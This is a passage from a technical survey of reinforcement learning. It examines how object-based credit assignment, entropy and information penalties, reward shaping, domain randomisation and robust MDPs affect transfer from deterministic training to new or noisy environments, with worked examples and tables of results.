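| 5 | Small fixed layout | A second small layout | SRL and SRL+CS took the cross and avoided the circle |
| 6 | Same small layout as in 5 | A third small layout | SRL and SRL+CS took the circle first in every game |

SRL did about as well as SRL+CS in the first experiment. This is expected, because with a single object the agent can't credit the wrong one and has no Q-values to add together.

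The fourth experiment is the test of zero-shot transfer to random layouts. The agents neither learned nor explored during the test.

| Agent | Crosses among objects collected | Input | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRL+CS | nearly 100% | Types and positions | d'Avila Garcez and colleagues |
| 2016 agent | 70% | Objects found in images | Garnelo and colleagues |
| DQN | 50% | Images | Garnelo and colleagues |
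| SRL | 15% | Types and positions | d'Avila Garcez and colleagues |

SRL+CS's percentage was higher in the random test than in training on the fixed layout, but probably because its random moves were switched off for the test. Its transfer gap is unknown, since nobody tested a version trained on random layouts under the same conditions. The gap can't be more than a few percentage points on this measure, because no agent can exceed 100%.

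SRL's 15% is below the 50% expected by chance. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues explain that SRL collected nothing in many runs, which lowered the average. If 70% of games ended with nothing collected and half the objects collected in the others were crosses, the average would be 15%. So SRL did not prefer circles, and it scored more points than Q-learning.

### How far the comparison goes

The lead over the 2016 agent and DQN does not isolate the effect of the two changes, because SRL+CS received perfect information about every object on the board, while the 2016 agent had to find objects in images and considered only those nearby. The figures for the 2016 agent and DQN come from the earlier paper, whose tests lasted 200 steps. When d'Avila Garcez and colleagues ran DQN themselves on the fixed layout, it did not perform reasonably well, which they attributed to having done little tuning. Garnelo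 and colleagues had reported almost 100%.

Comparing SRL with SRL+CS is fairer because both had the same input, but SRL may be an unusually weak baseline. It is supposed to be the 2016 agent with perfect object detection, yet it scored 15% where the original scored 70%. One possible reason is that the original's distance limit kept most objects out of the sum. SRL dropped that limit, so the division by squared distance in SRL+CS may partly restore its effect.

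The paper reports that each of the two changes helped and that only the combination performed well in all the tasks, but it gives no numbers for their separate effects. These results agree with the worked decision, but they don't show which change matters more.

As in the 2016 paper, the percentage doesn't measure how many objects an agent collected. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues criticize the 2016 paper for sometimes reporting only this percentage, and they also plot total points. But they then say SRL+CS collected almost all the positive objects in the random layouts, which is a different and stronger claim than the percentage supports.

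They describe the result as the first near-perfect zero-shot transfer in reinforcement learning, as far as they know. Independent replications are hard to find.

### A circle on a new side

The last two experiments used very small layouts, games of 10 moves, and a penalty of 10 points for touching a circle. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues trained 10 agents per algorithm on one layout, picked the best, and tested it on two others.

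In training, SRL and SRL+CS learned to reach the cross by moving up and to the right. That route also worked in the first test layout. In the second, it passed through a circle, and both agents took the circle before the cross in every game, scoring −10 + 1 = −9 points. DQN, which collected nothing, and Q-learning, which wandered at random, both did better. This is negative transfer, where training in one environment makes an agent do worse in another than it would have without that training.

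The agents had never moved up from directly below a circle. Q-learning stores a separate value for each combination of offset and action, so touching a circle by moving right doesn't update the value of touching one by moving up. That value was still zero, while the table for crosses favoured moving up. Neither of the two changes could help, because there had been no reward to credit and dividing zero by the squared distance still gives zero.

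The larger fixed layout had eight circles, which gave an exploring agent many more chances to touch a circle from every side. This may be why the same method transferred so well in the fourth experiment. Representing objects by type and relative position reduces the number of state-action pairs an agent has to try, but the agent still has to try the remaining pairs.

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues suggest that the result of a move often matters more than how the agent got there. If the agent stored one value for being on a circle, and knew where each move would take it, a single bad experience would cover all four directions.

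### What goes wrong when Q-values are added

SRL+CS also has a problem that comes from how it combines its tables. The general method, called Q-decomposition, dates from 2003. Separate learners each estimate Q-values for their own part of the reward, and a central program picks the action with the highest total.

Adding is correct if every learner evaluates the same policy. The total reward is the sum of its parts, so the expected totals add up too. But Q-learning uses the maximum over next actions, and each table takes its own maximum. The table for one cross assumes that the player will go there next, while the table for another assumes that the player will go somewhere else. Hence

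Σ max Q(s′, b) ≥ max Σ Q(s′, b)

with the sums over objects and each maximum over actions b. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every object. In the worked decision, the plain total for moving left was 2.20, although the player could earn at most 1.73 that way. The total for moving up was exactly right, because after taking the adjacent cross the player could go straight to the other two.

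Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that this error can stop an agent altogether. Suppose the agent has a wall directly below it and three fruits, each worth 1 point, two squares away: one above, one to the left and one to the right. Moving towards one fruit leaves that fruit one move away and the other two three moves away, so the discounted values add up to γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits two moves away, for a total of 3γ². When γ = 0.9, these totals are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall forever. The same happens for any γ between 0.5 and 1.

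SRL+CS used a γ of 0.9. Its division by squared distance doesn't help here because all three fruits are equally far away, so every value is divided by 4. If the upper fruit were only one square away, moving towards the wall would still have the higher plain total, 2.52 to 2.46. After the division, moving up would have the higher total, 1.36 to 1.31. The division therefore removes only some of these deadlocks. Deadlocks may also be why SRL so often collected nothing, though the paper doesn't examine this.

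Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, and observed the effect in Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruits in random places and two ghosts that move at random. With γ at 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 made it nearly optimal. They prove that a γ of 1/3 or less rules out attractors when there are four actions, no penalties, and every move can be undone. But a low γ makes distant rewards count for very little, so when they added random noise to the rewards, the agent could no longer detect fruits far away. They expect random transitions to cause similar trouble.

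*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, reports the same fault in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. Standing directly below the treasure, the agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its value for gold was calculated as if it could still fetch the gold later, and its value for treasure as if it could still take the treasure, even though taking the treasure would have ended the episode and given up the gold. The paper points out that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad, however long the agent trains.

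Their remedy changes one term in the update. The agent first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state, and then every learner uses that action instead of its own favourite:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a⁺) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the learner's own part of the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with tables and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the individual values and the overall policy converge to the correct ones. Laroche and colleagues reach a similar result if every learner sees the full state. In SRL+CS, each table covers only one object. The same offset can occur with many arrangements of the other objects, so a table can't show which action will have the highest total. In Pac-Boy, where each learner also had only partial information, the method always converged in practice and performed nearly as well as possible.

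### One reward function per object in Ms. Pac-Man

A year before SRL+CS, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) credited rewards by object in a much larger game. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) splits the game's reward into parts that sum to the original and trains a separate value function on each part.

The first test of HRA used a 10×10 grid with fruit in five of ten possible places. HRA clearly outperformed DQN with an identical network, so the gain came from how it divided the reward. It did best when each part estimated the value of moving at random from then on. All the parts then evaluate the same policy, so their sum is exactly that policy's value and there are no attractors. The drawback is that the agent becomes too cautious near danger, because a random walk beside a ghost or across a bridge often ends badly.

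In Ms. Pac-Man, every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own reward function. The agent learned the value of reaching each location on each of the game's four maps, then multiplied that value by the points for whatever object was there. The table compares the agent with human players and A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Random starts are positions taken from recorded human games.

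| Player | Fixed start | Random start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 | −6% |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 | −2% |
| A3C, images | 2,168 | 626 | −71% |
| A3C, object channels | 2,423 | 589 | −76% |

Giving A3C a separate channel for each kind of object made almost no difference, so describing the objects was not enough in this game. HRA's small loss is consistent with separate rewards helping an agent cope with unfamiliar starts, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. HRA also chose its first 50 actions in each training episode largely at random, which gave it varied positions to learn from. In addition, its designers supplied a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost. HRA learned each map separately, so the result doesn't show that it could play on a new one.

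An early version of HRA reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed those for eating pellets, so the agent had difficulty finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the two groups of values before adding them. Like SRL+CS, HRA needed a hand-made rule for how much each object should count.

They also showed that a high score from a fixed start is weak evidence of generalization. A version that recorded its actions on every level it completed without losing a life, and replayed them when the level came up again, reached the maximum possible score of 999,990.

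### Working out what caused a reward

The contact rule in SRL+CS suits games in which every reward comes from touching an object. If the player could shoot a distant enemy, no object would have an offset of (0, 0) when the points arrived, so the agent would learn nothing from them. A penalty of one point per step would be worse, because the reward would almost never be zero. The agent would then update its tables only on contact, and values would not spread back to squares further from the object.

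A more general rule has to infer which object affected which. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do this by asking what would have happened if an object had not been there. Object i affects object j in a given step if

P(next state of j | all objects) ≠ P(next state of j | all objects except i)

The agent can't rerun the step without the object, so it learns a model that predicts each object's next state with any of the others removed. If removing object i makes the observed outcome for object j much less likely, the agent records an interaction between them. The model's training data should include episodes in which some objects are absent, but the paper also offers an alternative for data without such episodes.

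Chuck and colleagues use this test to correct a fault much like the one in SRL. A robot that has to push a block to a target can learn from failures by treating the block's final position as the target. But a robot that never touches the block then gets full reward for leaving it in place. Keeping only the episodes in which the robot's actions affected the object made learning up to four times as efficient in simulated tasks such as air hockey and kitchen work, though this result doesn't measure transfer.

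Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, assign credit to earlier events instead of objects. A language model reads a record of the episode, lists the events that help explain each reward, and gives each event a weight. The program then moves the reward back to those events in proportion to their weights. For example, if a reward of 1 is explained by two events weighted 0.6 and 0.2, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The program can repeat the process if those events have explanations of their own.

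The total reward stays the same, as in SRL+CS, but here its timing changes. In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials to make tools, Corcoll and colleagues gave all the rewards for tools and similar achievements at the end of the episode. PPO hardly learned anything. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, their method scored about twice as high as LaRe, another method that uses a language model to assign credit. They did not test transfer from fixed to random environments.

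Some agents don't need to decide which object to credit. Derstroff and colleagues' agents feed all the objects' relative positions into one network with a single estimate of future reward, so they have no separate Q-values to update or add.

### Credit when moves can go wrong

In all six SRL+CS experiments, at most the layout changed between training and testing, and every move worked as intended in both. If the player could slip, the contact rule would still credit the right object, since a player who slips onto a circle is touching that circle. But even with correct credit, an agent trained without slips would not learn that walking past a circle is risky.

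An agent that trains with slips would also need a lower learning rate. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues set it to 1 because their transitions were deterministic. At that rate, each new outcome replaces the old estimate. If walking past a circle ends in a slip onto it one time in three, the expected loss is a third of a point, but the table would show a loss of a full point after each slip and zero after each safe step.

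## Reward terms that make a policy tolerate disturbance

Correct credit assignment lets an agent learn accurately about its training environment, but slips never happen there. A designer who expects slips in the test environment can add terms to the training reward, but some terms leave the best policy unchanged, however large they are.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best, a method known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward for each change in potential:

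F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the frozen lake, Φ could be minus the number of moves left to the goal, so every step closer earns something at once. The proof is short:

1. Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards are [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …
2. Each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains.
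3. The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. By the same reasoning, every action's Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s), and the ranking of actions stays the same.

Suppose a designer tries to keep an agent away from the cliff by giving the squares along the edge a potential of −10 and all others zero. With γ at 0.9, the five steps of the edge path earn extra rewards of −9, 1, 1, 1 and 10. Their discounted sum, −9 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 6.56, is 0, so the later rewards cancel the penalty and the agent still prefers the edge.

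Shaping can still help indirectly by changing which states the agent visits while learning, so a well-chosen potential can improve coverage. But it can't make an agent avoid a risk that doesn't exist in training.

### Penalties for danger and for risk

A penalty that the agent doesn't get back can change the best policy. Suppose the agent loses c extra points for each of the five steps along the edge. It now loses 5 + 5c points on that path and still loses 9 on the safe path, so it switches to the safe path if c is above 0.8.

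This threshold is almost the same as the one for slips. The safe path becomes better at a slip chance of 0.81% per step, and because a fall loses 100 points, that is an expected loss of about 0.81 points per step. A danger penalty is therefore an estimate of the slip chance multiplied by the points lost in a fall. The designer has to supply that estimate because deterministic training can't provide it.

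A more general approach is to penalize risk without specifying where the danger is. An agent could maximize its average score minus some multiple of the variance, or it could maximize its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score in its worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. In a deterministic environment, however, a deterministic policy gets the same score every time. The variance is zero and the CVaR equals the average score, so the edge path looks best under both objectives.

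If the policy is random, there is some risk to measure. An agent that takes one of four actions at random 2% of the time steps off the edge on 0.5% of its steps. It falls in about 2.5% of episodes, and if its other random moves do no harm, it loses 7.5 points on average on the edge path. That is still less than the 9 points it would lose on the safe path, so an agent that maximizes only its average return stays on the edge. But in the worst 10% of episodes, it loses about 30 points on average on the edge path, so an agent that maximizes CVaR takes the safe path. This agent has measured the risk from its own exploration, which may be quite different from the risk of slipping in the test.

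### Rewards for keeping options open

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over all actions a

The entropy H is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and log n if it chooses evenly among n actions. The agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of r + αH, where the weight α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. SAC, one of the algorithms in the walking-robot tests, maximizes this objective.

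The best policy for this objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q includes future entropy rewards. The value of a state is

V(s) = α log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/α), summed over all actions a

In maximum-entropy RL, the soft value of a state, α log Σ exp(Q/α), is about Q + α log n if n actions are equally good and the rest are much worse. So a state with three good actions is worth more than a state with only one, if all those actions have the same Q. Boltzmann exploration uses the same softmax formula to choose actions, but it doesn't reward the agent for reaching states with more good choices.

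Suppose an agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or a meadow for 8. Each route takes five steps, with three possible actions per step. On the bridge, only one action works and any other ends the episode with no points, while in the meadow all three work. With no discounting and an entropy bonus weighted by α, the bridge has a value of 10 and the meadow 8 + 5α log 3, so the meadow's value is higher once α exceeds 0.36. In the test, a different action replaces the chosen one 10% of the time. The bridge then yields 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.9 points on average, and the meadow still yields 8.

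| Weight α | Value of bridge in training | Value of meadow in training | How often the agent picks the meadow | Score without slips | Score with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | never | 10 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 9.1 | 1% | 10 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.7 | 82% | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 13.5 | 97% | 8.1 | 7.9 |

An agent trained with the slips would always take the meadow and score 8. The entropy term cuts the transfer gap from 2.1 points to 0.1, even though training includes no slips.

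The entropy term works here because the route with more options is also the safer one. It doesn't depend on how bad a fall would be. If each fall also subtracted 1,000 points from the score, the agent would learn practically the same policy, because it almost never falls in training. With α at 0.5, it would still cross the bridge 18% of the time, and its average score with slips would be about −68.

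### When having more options is misleading

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a deterministic example in which the entropy term favours the wrong choice. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then picks again. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and any other number loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1 point.

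The best policy goes to the good state. But only a tenth of the action range works there, so with α at 1 the entropy reward is log 10, or 2.3 points, lower than in the bad state, which outweighs the good state's advantage of about 2 points in task reward. SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO, the comparison algorithm, learned to go to the good one. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states like these to any task with continuous actions can make the best maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, without changing the true optimal policy.

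SAC's choice would be correct if the actions were noisy enough. If noise pushed the second number out of the safe range with probability q, the good state would be worth 1 − 21q points, which is below −1 when q is more than 9.5%. The entropy term makes the agent act as if precise control were unreliable, even when it is reliable.

The same problem appeared in simulated machines. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which need precise actions at critical moments. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with a realistic one. SAC did better than PPO in three other tasks, including one where the agent had to find its way around a wall. These are training results, so they show the harm the entropy term can do but not how well the policies transfer.

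Choosing actions more randomly can also increase risk. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that entropy rewards can lower CVaR by any amount. Suppose one action always earns 10 points, while another averages 9.9 but loses 100 points one time in ten. An agent that maximizes only expected reward always takes the first. With α at 1, a maximum-entropy agent takes the second 48% of the time because the averages are so close, and loses 100 points in about one episode in 20.

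### The robustness theorem

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximum-entropy training raises a lower bound on the agent's score under disturbances. The agent has to train on a modified, "pessimistic" reward:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a)

Here T is the number of steps in an episode, r must be positive, and the second term is the entropy of the next state in the training environment. The theorem covers an adversary who can change the transition probabilities from p to p̃. At each step, the change uses up an amount

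log Σ p(s′ | s, a) / p̃(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a and next states s′

and the expected total over an episode can't exceed a budget ε. The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. Making a common training transition rare is expensive. The proof has three steps:

1. Rewrite the agent's score under p̃ as an average over training episodes, weighting each episode by how much more or less likely p̃ makes it.
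2. Take logarithms. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, the weights become a penalty of log p − log p̃ at each step, subtracted from the pessimistic reward.
3. Find the worst penalty the budget allows. The entropy of the agent's actions and of the next states offsets part of it, which is why more entropy raises the bound.

If J is the agent's total pessimistic reward plus entropy in training, then

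lowest score under disturbance ≥ T e^(J − ε)

The published formula leaves out ε, which Ashlag and colleagues restore in their version. Without ε, the bound can exceed the highest possible score. For an agent that chooses at random between two actions for five steps and earns 1 point per step, the bound would be 5 × 2⁵ = 160, although the maximum score is 5.

The guarantee is weak when training is deterministic. Suppose there are four actions and each test step slips with probability p. For each action, the ratio of training to test probability is 1/(1 − p) for the outcome seen in training and zero for the others, so each step uses log 4 − log(1 − p) of the budget. Even a completely random policy's entropy offsets only the log 4, so over T steps the bound guarantees at most (1 − p)ᵀ of the training score. But any policy with positive rewards keeps at least that share, because (1 − p)ᵀ is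 the chance of an episode without slips. With five steps and 10% slips, that share is 59%, but the theorem guarantees only 14% for a policy that chooses evenly among three of the four actions.

The theorem doesn't apply to deterministic training when states are continuous, as in most robot simulations. It requires the next state's entropy to be finite, but in this case the entropy is minus infinity. The evidence for entropy rewards in deterministic training is therefore mainly experimental.

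Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no term based only on the policy and the training transitions can exactly measure the worst case over a set of changed transitions. If every state and action gives the same reward, changing the transitions can't affect the score, so the correct adjustment is zero, but an entropy term would generally not be zero. An exact term therefore has to depend on the rewards, as the 1,000-point fall also suggests.

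### Penalties for using information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge the agent for the information it takes from its observations. An encoder φ turns each state s into a compact description z, with some random variation, and a model m predicts the next description from the current one and the action. The reward becomes

r + λ [ log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′) ]

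If the encoder gives the new description a probability of 1/2 and the model gave it only 1/8, the observation contained two bits of information that the model had not predicted, and the agent's reward falls by 2λ. The program adjusts λ, the penalty per bit, to keep the agent within a set number of bits.

The agent can save bits by ignoring irrelevant details or by staying where events are easy to predict. In a driving simulation, agents with a tight bit limit overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car ahead. Driving within 15 metres of another car took more bits.

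In a fully deterministic environment, this penalty gives the agent much less reason to be careful. Everything after the start follows from the agent's actions, so it can learn to walk along the cliff edge from memory. A policy that uses no information is open-loop, and random transitions disrupt open-loop policies most. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent that uses little information loses little by ignoring its observations completely, but their proof covers only the training environment. The agent can still have some reason to prefer safer states, because random variation in the encoder may change its actions.

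They also limit how far a policy's score in a deterministic environment can differ from its average in a random one. This result assumes that the deterministic environment is a sample from the random one, which is true of a slippery lake with a fixed seed but not of a lake with no slips.

### Tests with the policy fixed

Eysenbach and Levine ran the most relevant experiment for random transitions. They trained agents with different entropy weights to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm, then displaced the puck in a random direction at step 20 of each test episode. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy weight coped with larger displacements. The paper plots the average score for each weight over 100 episodes but doesn't give the numbers.

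They also tested changed layouts in a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, searching for the worst place to move the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy agents both succeeded almost every time after small moves. With moves of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and both failed after larger moves. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary agent always took the same one.

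Adding noise to an ordinary policy doesn't have the same effect as maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent moved precisely past costly areas and varied its route only afterwards, which often took it around a new obstacle. An ordinary agent with random noise could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the costly areas.

Ashlag and colleagues compared this policy entropy with state entropy, which rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states. Policy entropy tends to produce variations on one route, while state entropy encourages several different routes. They trained agents on an empty grid with a fixed start and goal, then tested them with new obstacles or a new goal, using 25 training runs and 200 test episodes per policy. Agents with both terms did best when a large wall blocked part of the grid or when the goal moved. Policy entropy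 alone had a slight advantage when small obstacles were scattered across the grid. None of the three tests changed the effects of the agent's moves.

The same is true of *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy, 2024). The study compared SAC, which trains a random policy, with TD3, which trains a deterministic one. Both policies had to keep a quadcopter hovering at a fixed point after starting from random positions, and both acted deterministically in the tests. SAC adjusted its entropy weight automatically during training.

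| Training range (metres from the target, sideways) | Test start (x, y, height) | Inside the training range? | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | yes, at the corner | stable | stable |
| up to 0.5 | −0.8, 0.8, 1.4 | no | crashed | not reported |
| up to 0.5 | −1.5, 1.5, 2 | no | not reported | stable |
| up to 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | yes, at the corner | crashed | stable |
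| up to 2.5 | 3.5, 3.5, 3 | no | not reported | stable |

SAC's starts outside the training range were further from the target than TD3's, so the comparison probably isn't biased towards SAC. But each result is from a single flight, and the simulator had no wind or motor noise. The study is evidence that SAC learned to handle a wider range of starting positions, but it doesn't show whether either policy would cope with random transitions.

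SAC's training score in the smaller range was also about 16 times TD3's, 2,750,000 against 175,000. The gap matters less than its size suggests, because the reward includes one divided by the distance to the target. A policy that hovered 0.4 millimetres from the target throughout an episode would earn roughly the lower score, and one that hovered 0.03 millimetres away would earn roughly the higher score.

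Eysenbach and colleagues tested their information penalty by randomly removing observations, which none of their agents had experienced in training. When many observations were missing, the compressed policies kept more of their reward than policies that used a separately trained model to fill in the missing ones. On a four-legged robot, the compressed policies also coped better with a heavier body and less friction. Those changes stayed fixed, so the results don't show how the robot would handle random slips.

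None of these comparisons includes an agent trained under the same disturbance as the test, so the transfer gaps are unknown.

### Lower scores and the choice of weight

These terms usually lower the agent's reward when there is no disturbance. Eysenbach and colleagues call this their method's main limitation and think it is probably unavoidable. On Walker2d, their agent scored 3,562 when limited to 0.3 bits per observation, while the next-best method scored 1,978 under the same limit. Less restricted agents can score higher. Ashlag and colleagues kept the loss small by using the largest weight on their term that lowered the training score by less than 5%.

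No single entropy weight α suits every task. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, α must also be ten times as large to produce the same policy. Eysenbach and Levine used 0.01 for pushing the puck and 10 for pressing a button, and found that only relatively large weights made agents robust. In the quadcopter study, SAC with a fixed weight scored lower than SAC with automatic adjustment. But automatic adjustment steers the policy toward a target entropy, which the designer still has to choose without knowing how strong the test disturbances will be.

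State entropy also has to be estimated from enough data. If each estimate uses only one episode, an agent can increase it by always taking the longest possible route, which visits many states but leaves the agent no alternative when something blocks the way. In the puck task, Ashlag and colleagues found that estimating from only a few episodes could make state entropy less useful than policy entropy. The agents' scores without disturbance hardly changed, so the problem showed up only when they were tested with disturbance.

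A designer therefore can't choose the weight from scores in the deterministic environment, which are highest with a weight of zero on the bridge and in the meadow. To choose well, the designer needs either an estimate of the test disturbances or some trials with randomness, which could also be used for training.

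## Adding limited randomness to training

A designer can also add some randomness to the training environment. The agent then experiences disturbances directly, so no reward term has to substitute for them. But the designer still has to decide what to randomise and by how much, and the right choice depends on the test environment.

### Four kinds of training randomness

| Method | What the agent maximizes | What the designer supplies | What it leaves uncovered |
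|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | Average score over starting states drawn from p₀ | A range of layouts | Random events during the episode |
| Action noise | Average score when a random action replaces the chosen one with probability q | The noise rate q | Events that no action of the agent can cause |
| Domain randomisation | Average score over rules drawn from a distribution ρ | The parameters to vary and their ranges | Rules outside the ranges |
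| Robust Markov decision process | Lowest score over a set U of possible rules | The set U | Rules outside U |

Random starts are suited to tests in which only the layout changes. For example, the penetration-testing agents that trained on newly generated networks kept their scores on other new networks. But an agent can't learn about slips from any number of layouts if every move still has only one outcome.

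An agent trained with action noise learns about slips. Unlike in ε-greedy exploration, the environment swaps the action without telling the agent, so the agent attributes the result to the action it chose. On the cliff, suppose one of the four actions leads off the edge and the other replacements do no harm. A noise rate q above about 3.2% then raises the chance of a fall above 0.81% per step, and the safe path becomes the better one to learn.

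Domain randomisation draws the parameters ξ of the environment, such as a robot's mass or the friction of the floor, at the start of each episode. The objective is

max over π of Σ ρ(ξ) J(π, E_ξ), summed over all settings ξ

where E_ξ is the environment with those parameters. Desai, Karnan and colleagues, in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, point out that after the draw, a deterministic simulator still generates the whole episode. A robot trained this way practises on many floors, but each floor behaves consistently from the first step to the last. It gets no practice on a floor whose grip changes from step to step, unless the designer also adds noise within the episode.

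Robust Markov decision processes, which date from around 2005, replace the average with the worst case:

max over π of min J(π, P), with the minimum over all transition functions P in U

A common choice of U lets each transition probability differ from an estimate by at most κ. Adversarial training has a similar aim but uses a second agent, which learns to apply the disturbances that most reduce the first agent's performance.

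The two objectives can favour different policies even when the designer has the same information. Suppose the slip chance on the cliff lies between 0 and 1%, with all values equally likely. The edge path then loses 7.5 points on average and 9.9 at worst, while the safe path always loses 9. Domain randomisation favours the edge path, and the worst-case objective favours the safe path. If the test environment has no slips, the worst-case agent loses 4 more points than it would have on the edge path. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, call worst-case analysis overly pessimistic for this kind of reason. The range can matter more than the objective, though. With slip chances of 0 to 5%, the edge path loses 16.7 points on average, and both objectives favour the safe path.

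Planning for the worst case can also lead to the riskier choice if U has the wrong shape. Suppose U lets 1% of the probability at each step move to any outcome, including a fall. The adversary can then throw the agent off the cliff even from the safe path, where it has nine chances to do so instead of the edge's five. The worst-case losses are 17.6 points for the safe path and 9.9 for the edge, so the agent walks along the edge. To avoid this, the designer has to know that slips only move the agent to neighbouring squares.

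### Go-Explore: search first, then retrain

Training can also start without randomness and add it later. Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore*, does this for Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. Its first stage searches a deterministic emulator:

1. The program shrinks each screen to a coarse image and groups screens that look alike into a "cell". For every cell it stores the best sequence of actions found so far that leads there.
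2. It picks a cell and restores the emulator to the saved state, which takes it there instantly.
3. It plays random actions from that point, then stores any new cells and any better routes to old ones.

Like the Brute, this stage produces recorded sequences of actions, which would fail if replayed with sticky actions. The second stage uses the recordings as demonstrations and trains the agent with sticky actions switched on. The agent first practises from near the end of a recording and moves to earlier starting points as it improves. The table shows results for five of the eleven games that went through both stages.

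| Game | Recorded sequences, no randomness | Retrained policy, sticky actions | Best earlier agent | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

The retrained policy scored higher than the recordings in seven of the eleven games, lower in three and the same in Freeway. It could beat them despite the harder conditions because the second stage is better at fine adjustments and learned from ten separate searches.

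The second stage retrains the agent on the same game with the same randomness as the test, so this isn't zero-shot transfer from deterministic training. The performance drop also can't be calculated from the table, because the first column doesn't show what the recordings would score under sticky actions. The table does show that a deterministic environment can be useful for finding rewards, even when finishing training there works badly.

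The fairness of the comparison with earlier agents is debatable. An agent that trains with sticky actions throughout has to play its way back to a promising point every time, and may fail on the way. Go-Explore restores a saved state, which a physical robot cannot do, so it arguably solves an easier exploration problem. The paper argues that researchers already train most robots in simulators, which can save and restore their state, and that the final policy is evaluated on the standard test. It also describes a version of Go-Explore that returns to earlier states by following a learned policy. This version can handle randomness throughout training, which answers the objection more directly.

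### Training on two slip probabilities and testing between them

Nikulski and colleagues studied a method whose agent can use the slip probability as an input. They write the value of an action as a product of three parts:

Q(s, a) = pᵀ τ(s, a) w

The vector w gives the value of each kind of event. The vector p describes the rules as a mixture of basic transitions, such as "the move works" and "the agent slides sideways". A neural network learns the matrix τ, which contains the expected future amount of each kind of event under each basic transition. Given a new w and p, the agent can recalculate its Q-values without further training.

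The experiment used a 3×4 grid with one blocked square, a goal worth 1 point and a trap worth −1. Each move succeeds with a set probability, and otherwise the agent slides to one side. The agents trained on two or four versions of the grid and were all tested on the same 620 combinations of move probability (0.65 to 0.95) and step reward (−0.20 to −0.01). Accuracy is the share of squares on which the agent chose the best action, averaged over the combinations. The baseline, USFA, is an earlier method that adapts to new rewards but has no input for the environment's rules.

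| Agent | Move probabilities in training | Step rewards in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.65 and 0.95 | −0.02 and −0.2 | 93.6% |
| Full method, one step reward | 0.65 and 0.95 | −0.1 | 91.3% |
| Full method, one move probability | 0.8 | −0.02 and −0.2 | 86.8% |
| USFA | 0.65 and 0.95 | −0.02 and −0.2 | 86.7% |

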